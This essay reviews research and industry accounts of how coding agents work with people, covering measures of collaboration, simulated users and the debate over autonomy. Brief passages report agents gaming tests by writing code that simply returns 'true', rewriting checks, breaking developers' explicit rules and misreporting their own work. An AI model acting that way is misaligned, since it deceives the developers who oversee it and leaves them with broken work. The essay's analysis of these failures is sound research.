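They support this by looking at code that had already passed the tests on SWE-bench. The agents' changes were consistently longer than the reference solutions, which makes them slower to check. Two language models then compared what the code did with what the reference did, and both found at least one difference in 57 per cent of the passing solutions. About 20 per cent lacked something that the reference included, and more than 10 per cent made unrelated changes.

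A difference from the reference isn't necessarily a mistake, because a task description may allow several solutions, but the researchers told the models to treat the reference as correct. The 57 per cent is therefore better evidence of how much the tests leave undecided than of how often agents are wrong. Somebody still has to decide those points, and passing the tests doesn't show whether the user would have agreed with the decisions.

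Records of real use give the argument moderate support. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers working with coding agents. Users corrected the agent, reported a failure or interrupted it in about half of all turns, and only 59 per cent of the agents' code ended up in the users' saved changes. But a language model rated 87.5 per cent of the sessions at least 50 out of 100 for success, so most users seem to have got much of what they wanted after some trouble.

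These problems may also be getting rarer. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 sessions, some from an earlier release of the same data, and found that visible breakdowns between developers and agents became less frequent over time. However, a growing share of the breakdowns involved agents breaking a developer's explicit rules or misreporting their own work. Raising agents' task-solving scores wouldn't necessarily fix either problem.

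### Four measures and a portfolio website

Wang, Yang and colleagues propose four measures of how well an agent works with a person. Their example is someone who asks an agent to build a personal portfolio website. In the version below, the user is a photographer and the details are invented.

*Task alignment* is how closely the agent's understanding of the task matches the user's:

*task alignment = similarity (what the user intends, what the agent infers)*

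Suppose the photographer asks for "a simple site for my work" and has five things in mind: a plain layout, large images, a contact form, projects grouped by theme, and no prices. The agent infers four: a plain layout, a contact form, projects grouped by date, and a price list. The two lists contain seven different items and share two, so one simple score would be 2/7, or 29 per cent. The researchers suggest measures such as overlap in wording. That measure could mislead here, because "grouped by theme" and "grouped by date" share most of their words but describe different websites.

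*Steerability* is how well the agent responds when the user steps in:

*steerability = average similarity (what the agent does after an intervention, what the user wanted it to do)*

If the photographer asks the agent to remove an animation from the gallery, it should do that and change nothing else. An agent that rebuilds the whole page has responded to the request, but would score lower. The user also needs chances to step in, so a supplementary measure compares the points where the agent offers a choice with those in an expert's demonstration. It is useful to ask which of two layouts the photographer prefers before building either, but not to ask permission to create each file.

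*Verifiability* is how often the user judges the agent's work correctly:

*verifiability = average agreement (the user's judgement, the correct judgement)*

The researchers leave the choice of agreement measure open and give accuracy as an example, but accuracy can be high even when the user checks nothing. Suppose the agent produces ten versions of the site and eight work. A photographer who approves all ten without looking is right 80 per cent of the time. If a better agent gets 95 per cent of its sites right, the same photographer scores 95 per cent, although the sites are no easier to check. Cohen's kappa is a safer choice because it corrects for chance agreement and would be zero in both cases.

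*Adaptability* is how much the agent improves with experience:

*adaptability = average (performance after k sessions − performance at the start)*

An agent that remembers the photographer's dislike of animation should do better on the next site. Wang, Yang and colleagues criticise earlier work on adaptability for measuring only task success and not whether the user benefits. Their own formula has the same weakness unless "performance" includes the user's effort. If "performance" covers only whether the site works, an agent gets no credit for saving the photographer from repeating an instruction.

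These four parts of the work overlap. For example, when the photographer checks the site and finds a price list, the agent has to work out again what the photographer meant.

### Which measures researchers can compute

| Measure | What researchers need | What they have |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptability | A series of related tasks and a way to score them | Enough to compute it now, if passing tests is the score |
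| Verifiability | People's judgements of work whose correctness is known | Enough for small studies, which are expensive |
| Steerability | People's interventions and what each should have led to | Logs of interventions, but not of the intended results |
| Task alignment | What users intended, including what they didn't write | Mostly indirect signs, such as complaints |

A researcher can measure adaptability by running an agent through a series of tasks and comparing it with a copy that has no memory of them. The other measures need data from people, and Wang, Yang and colleagues write that open records of conversations between people and coding agents are "starkly lacking".

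*SWE-chat* partly fills this gap. Its 229,000 prompts show what users typed and when they interrupted the agent. But its labels for what users wanted, such as "debug" or "create new code", are too broad to show what the code was supposed to do, and 31.5 per cent of prompts are labelled "other". The developers also volunteered to publish their sessions, and Baumann and colleagues describe them as early adopters.

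Tang and colleagues get closer to what developers intended by looking for their objections to what the agent did. They identified 16,118 episodes of objection, and in 27 per cent of them the agent had misunderstood what the developer wanted. One developer asked for pagination, meaning separate pages to click through, and got a single page that kept loading more items as the user scrolled. In 44 per cent of these misunderstandings, the developer had left an important detail out of the request.

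More often, in 38 per cent of episodes, the agent broke a rule the developer had stated. This is easier to measure because the rule is in the log, so researchers don't have to guess at unstated wishes. But the method only catches problems that developers complain about. If the photographer deletes the price list without complaining, the conversation contains no sign of a problem.

Wang, Yang and colleagues also suggest training simulated users on real interactions, which would make data on intent and interventions much cheaper to collect. *SWE-Together* (2026) tests coding agents with a simulated user of this kind. In sessions with six of the seven models, the simulated user made 72 to 74 per cent of the real user's requests. The narrow range makes comparisons between the models fairer, but the simulated user still left out about a quarter of the real user's requests.

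Simulated users can also be too easy to please. In an example from *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), an agent was supposed to deliver logo and banner images. It left the folder empty, and the simulated user called the result "perfect". An agent trained with such users might learn that it doesn't need to produce the images. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites other studies finding that simulated users were too cooperative and that agents' success depended on which simulator the researchers chose.

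*SWE-WhatIf* (2026) describes a stricter check. It takes a session in which the real user objected to something an agent did, then replays it with one agent that repeats the action and another that avoids it. If the simulated user is realistic, the session should go better with the second agent, after allowing for the burden on the user. This tests whether the simulator reacts to known complaints, but it can't reveal wishes the real user never expressed.

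### Finding work, copying it and sharing it

People who want agent research to start from human work may mean any of three things. They may think that researchers should study human workflows to find out where agents would be useful, that agents would perform better if they copied those workflows, or that researchers should build agents to work with people. Wang, Yang and colleagues defend the third claim.

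None of these implies the others. A developer could watch analysts for a week and discover that cleaning store files takes up most of their time. The developer could then build an agent that cleans the files in a way no analyst would, without ever interacting with one. Studying the work would have been worthwhile even though the agent neither copied the analysts nor collaborated with them.

The case for studying workflows is the strongest of the three. Existing benchmarks focus too heavily on computing to show what other workers need, and recordings such as KOLAB's can show what people do with an agent's output after they leave the chat. Someone who wants to automate a whole job also needs this information, because it is hard to replace work without knowing what it involves.

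### The receipts and the missing files

Wang, Shao and colleagues tried having agents copy human workflows on two tasks that agents had failed. In the first, an agent had invented figures for scanned bills. The researchers gave it a written workflow taken from a recording of a person doing the task. The agent then followed the person's procedure, looking at the bills one by one, extracting the figures from each, and combining them in a correct Excel file.

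The researchers had attributed the original failure partly to the agent's weak vision. But if the agent could read the bills when it took them one at a time, some of the problem must have been its approach. The workflow gave it a method it hadn't found by itself.

The same kind of help didn't work on the data analysis task that Manus completed only after a person had gathered the files. A program can readily do this analysis, and the researchers think the agent already knew the steps but couldn't carry one of them out. If so, a description of how a person did that step wouldn't enable the agent to do it.

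These were demonstrations on single tasks, and the agent might have read the bills correctly on a second attempt without help. Still, the results suggest that a human workflow is most useful when an agent lacks a workable method. Even then, the agent should copy only the steps that help. Looking at each bill separately makes sense, but an agent that also edited a large spreadsheet by hand, as people do, would lose much of its speed.

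### The case for autonomy first

The best-known argument against copying people is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), which argues that general methods that can use more and more computing power eventually beat methods based on human knowledge. In 1997, a chess computer that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Researchers who had tried to give computers a human understanding of chess objected that this "was not how people played chess". In Go, search and self-play overtook methods based on human knowledge about 20 years later. Sutton sees the same pattern in speech recognition and computer vision.

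In each case, building in human knowledge helped at first, so researchers kept doing it. But computing power kept getting cheaper, and methods designed around human knowledge were less able to use it. Sutton advises researchers to build systems that can make discoveries, and to stop building in "how we think we think".

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) apply a similar argument to training data. They expect agents to become superhuman by learning mainly from their own experience. As Crouse (2025) reports in *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*, they think what AI can learn from human data "is rapidly approaching a limit" in mathematics, coding and science. On this view, human methods reflect human limits. For example, the people Wang, Shao and colleagues recorded often reread their instructions, but an agent that remembers every detail would gain little by copying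 that habit.

This is a good argument against copying human workflows in the long run, but it is less useful for deciding what agents should be for. A chess program can learn by playing itself millions of times because the rules determine who won each game. No such rules define a good sales report, and an agent can't discover through self-play what a particular manager wants to know.

Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy and builds training environments for AI, makes a broader case for autonomy. In *The future of AI is already written*, its founders Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) say that deciding between automating jobs and assisting workers is "a false choice". They mean that agents which fully replace people will be so much more useful that somebody will inevitably build them, not that one agent can do both.

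Barnett and colleagues use the example of cleaning rooms. A vacuum cleaner helps a person clean faster, but someone still has to be in every room, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. They accept that AI will augment workers in the short run, because its abilities are limited, but they expect full replacements to prevail eventually.

The example shows why people become a bottleneck when agents could do everything else. It also assumes that everyone agrees on what a clean room is. Someone may still have to tell the robots whether the papers on the floor are rubbish or unfinished work. Barnett and colleagues argue that technology follows a fixed course, citing inventions that several people made independently, such as the telephone. Those cases suggest that a useful invention is hard to prevent, but they don't show that every job can be done without human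 input.

In an earlier and more cautious Mechanize essay, *How to fully automate software engineering*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) invoke the bitter lesson but expect the route to full automation to begin with data from human professionals. A model that always fails gets no useful reward from reinforcement learning, so it needs human examples to get started. They also admit that it is hard to grade how well an agent follows open-ended instructions from a customer who doesn't have a full specification in mind. Without such grades, they write, we can't know whether an agent can act as an independent engineer. Wang, Yang and colleagues face much the same research problem, although their goal is the opposite.

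### When people become the bottleneck

Some companies already treat human review as the main constraint. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that built a software product without writing any code by hand. Agents wrote about a million lines in five months, which the team estimates is a tenth of the time the work would usually take. As the agents produced more, the bottleneck became how much people could check.

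Wang, Yang and colleagues would have predicted this problem. They want to make agents' work easier for people to check, whereas the OpenAI team had agents do most of the checking. The team gave the agents access to the product's screens and logs so they could test their own changes, and moved almost all code review to other agents. The engineers used to spend every Friday cleaning up poor code. Now agents automatically apply standards that the engineers wrote down as rules.

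The security company StrongDM goes further, with a rule that "Code must not be reviewed by humans", according to McCarthy (2026) in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*. Ordinary tests weren't enough, because agents found shortcuts such as writing a program that simply returned "true". The team therefore writes scenarios describing what a user should be able to do, and often keeps them outside the code so that agents can't rewrite them. It then estimates what share of runs through these scenarios would satisfy the user.

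Both accounts come from companies describing their own work, and OpenAI sells the agent it used. Lopopolo warns against assuming the approach will work elsewhere without similar investment, and doesn't know how well the code's structure will hold up over several years. Still, both teams found that people could stop reading most of the code, but had to state what they wanted. OpenAI's engineers still set priorities and turned users' feedback into acceptance criteria, and StrongDM uses scenarios for a similar purpose.

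### Three objections and their answers

Wang, Yang and colleagues reply to three objections, with mixed success.

One objection is that AI will soon take over coding, so research on how people work with coding agents will be out of date. One reply is that human effort will move to specifying and evaluating software, much as programmers moved from assembly language to Python. Many decisions also depend on an organisation's habits or on something only one person knows. OpenAI's and StrongDM's experience fits this reply well, as do the findings of *SWE-chat*. Agents wrote more than 99 per cent of the saved code in 41 per cent of its sessions, but even in those sessions the most common type of user was an expert who kept making detailed corrections.

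But the reply doesn't show how much human work will remain. If one person can specify a product in a day, and building it used to take ten people a year, people are still involved, but not many. The researchers also point to the growing market for tools that help programmers review and edit code. That market shows what people want with today's agents, and the tools might sell less well once agents need less help.

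Researchers can answer the objection that studies with people cost too much by using cheaper substitutes, including simulated users, language models as judges, and standard measures of code complexity. They can also collect data from ordinary use. The coding company Cursor analysed users' decisions to accept or reject its suggestions, more than 400 million a day, and learned that the timing of a suggestion matters as much as its content.

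This answers the objection for simple signals at companies with many users. But a university researcher doesn't have 400 million decisions a day to analyse, and a rejected suggestion doesn't show what the user wanted instead. Complexity measures describe the code, but they don't measure whether the photographer understands it. Simulated users aren't a reliable substitute for real ones because they still praise missing work, so data on intent remain hard to collect.

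The last objection is that researchers should improve capabilities first and leave people's needs to product designers, as the bitter lesson might suggest. Wang, Yang and colleagues reply that it matters what researchers scale towards, though they don't object to scaling itself. They cite the step from GPT-3 to ChatGPT, in which training on people's preferences turned a research model into a popular conversational product.

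This is their best reply. Sutton warns against building human methods into a system, but people can choose the goal and let a general method work out how to reach it. Their claim that better collaborators "will not emerge for free" is weaker. More capable models tended to collaborate better inside Claude Code, though not inside Terminus-2, so some of the improvement may come without special effort.

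In their main text, Wang, Yang and colleagues insist that human-centred interaction isn't a temporary workaround for immature models. They are less certain in their appendix, where they ask whether collaboration is a goal in itself or just a way to collect human signals for agents that will eventually work alone, and answer, "The truth is, we don't know." They acknowledge that in the second case their proposals could speed up the replacement of knowledge workers. They believe people will always be necessary, but they argue only that research is pursuing full autonomy too early, before anyone understands what good collaboration looks like.

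That narrower claim is easier to defend, and most of the measures would be useful either way. An agent that builds the photographer's site alone still has to understand the request, and the photographer still has to decide whether to publish the result. Steerability, though, would matter less if people rarely stepped in.

### What fully reliable agents would still need

*A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also argues that researchers should put collaboration before autonomy, but mainly for safety and accountability. Agents make things up, misread ambiguous instructions and can't bear legal responsibility for harm. A person who works with an agent can correct it, clarify the instructions and take responsibility for the result.

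They express the trade-off as a formula for the usefulness of a system:

*U = V × S − Cₕ − Cₑ*

*V* is the value of a successful task, *S* is the success rate, *Cₕ* is the cost of human involvement and *Cₑ* is the cost of errors. The best amount of human involvement maximizes *U*.

Suppose a correct sales report is worth $200. An agent working alone succeeds 80 per cent of the time, and its errors cost an average of $50 per report, so *U* is $110. If an analyst spends $40 worth of time helping, the success rate rises to 95 per cent and the average cost of errors falls to $5, so *U* is $145. If a better agent working alone succeeds 99 per cent of the time and its errors cost an average of $2, *U* is $196. Even if the analyst's help removed every remaining error, it would cost $40 and reduce *U* to $160.

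Zou and colleagues accept this implication and expect the best amount of human involvement to fall as AI improves. Their recommendation therefore applies to the present stage of AI development, and by their own formula it should stop applying to any task once agents do it reliably enough.

If agents always did correctly what people asked, people would have no errors to catch, and the argument from reliability would no longer apply. The argument from ambiguity would still partly apply. A reliable agent could resolve many unclear requests by checking past reports and could ask about the rest, though Baumann and colleagues found that coding agents rarely ask now. But if head office hasn't decided how to count returned goods, the agent can't look up the answer. Somebody has to decide, though this might take a minute and wouldn't require anyone to share the rest of the work.

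The need for accountability would remain too, but it doesn't require collaboration. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) points out that existing legal frameworks assume somebody looked at the work, while at StrongDM nobody reads the code. The law could close that gap by making a company liable for whatever its agents do, whether or not an employee checked their work.

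Zou and colleagues suggest that the human operator or supervisor can often be held responsible. This makes it simpler to assign blame, but it may be unfair, because a supervisor, like Bainbridge's plant operators, may have no realistic chance of noticing that the machine is wrong. It makes more sense to hold someone responsible if they can refuse to use the agent, limit what it does or take the time to check it.

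A different safety argument would apply even to very reliable agents. Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, use "fully autonomous" for a system that develops its own objectives without responsible human oversight. They reject the idea that such systems will become acceptable after some date, because some of the risks they describe have no time limit. A system that pursues a harmful goal nobody gave it is more dangerous if it is good at its work. This is a strong reason for people to keep control of agents' goals and to be able to stop them. But an agent that prepares a whole sales report at a manager's request hasn't set its own objective, so the argument is no reason to keep an analyst cleaning the files.
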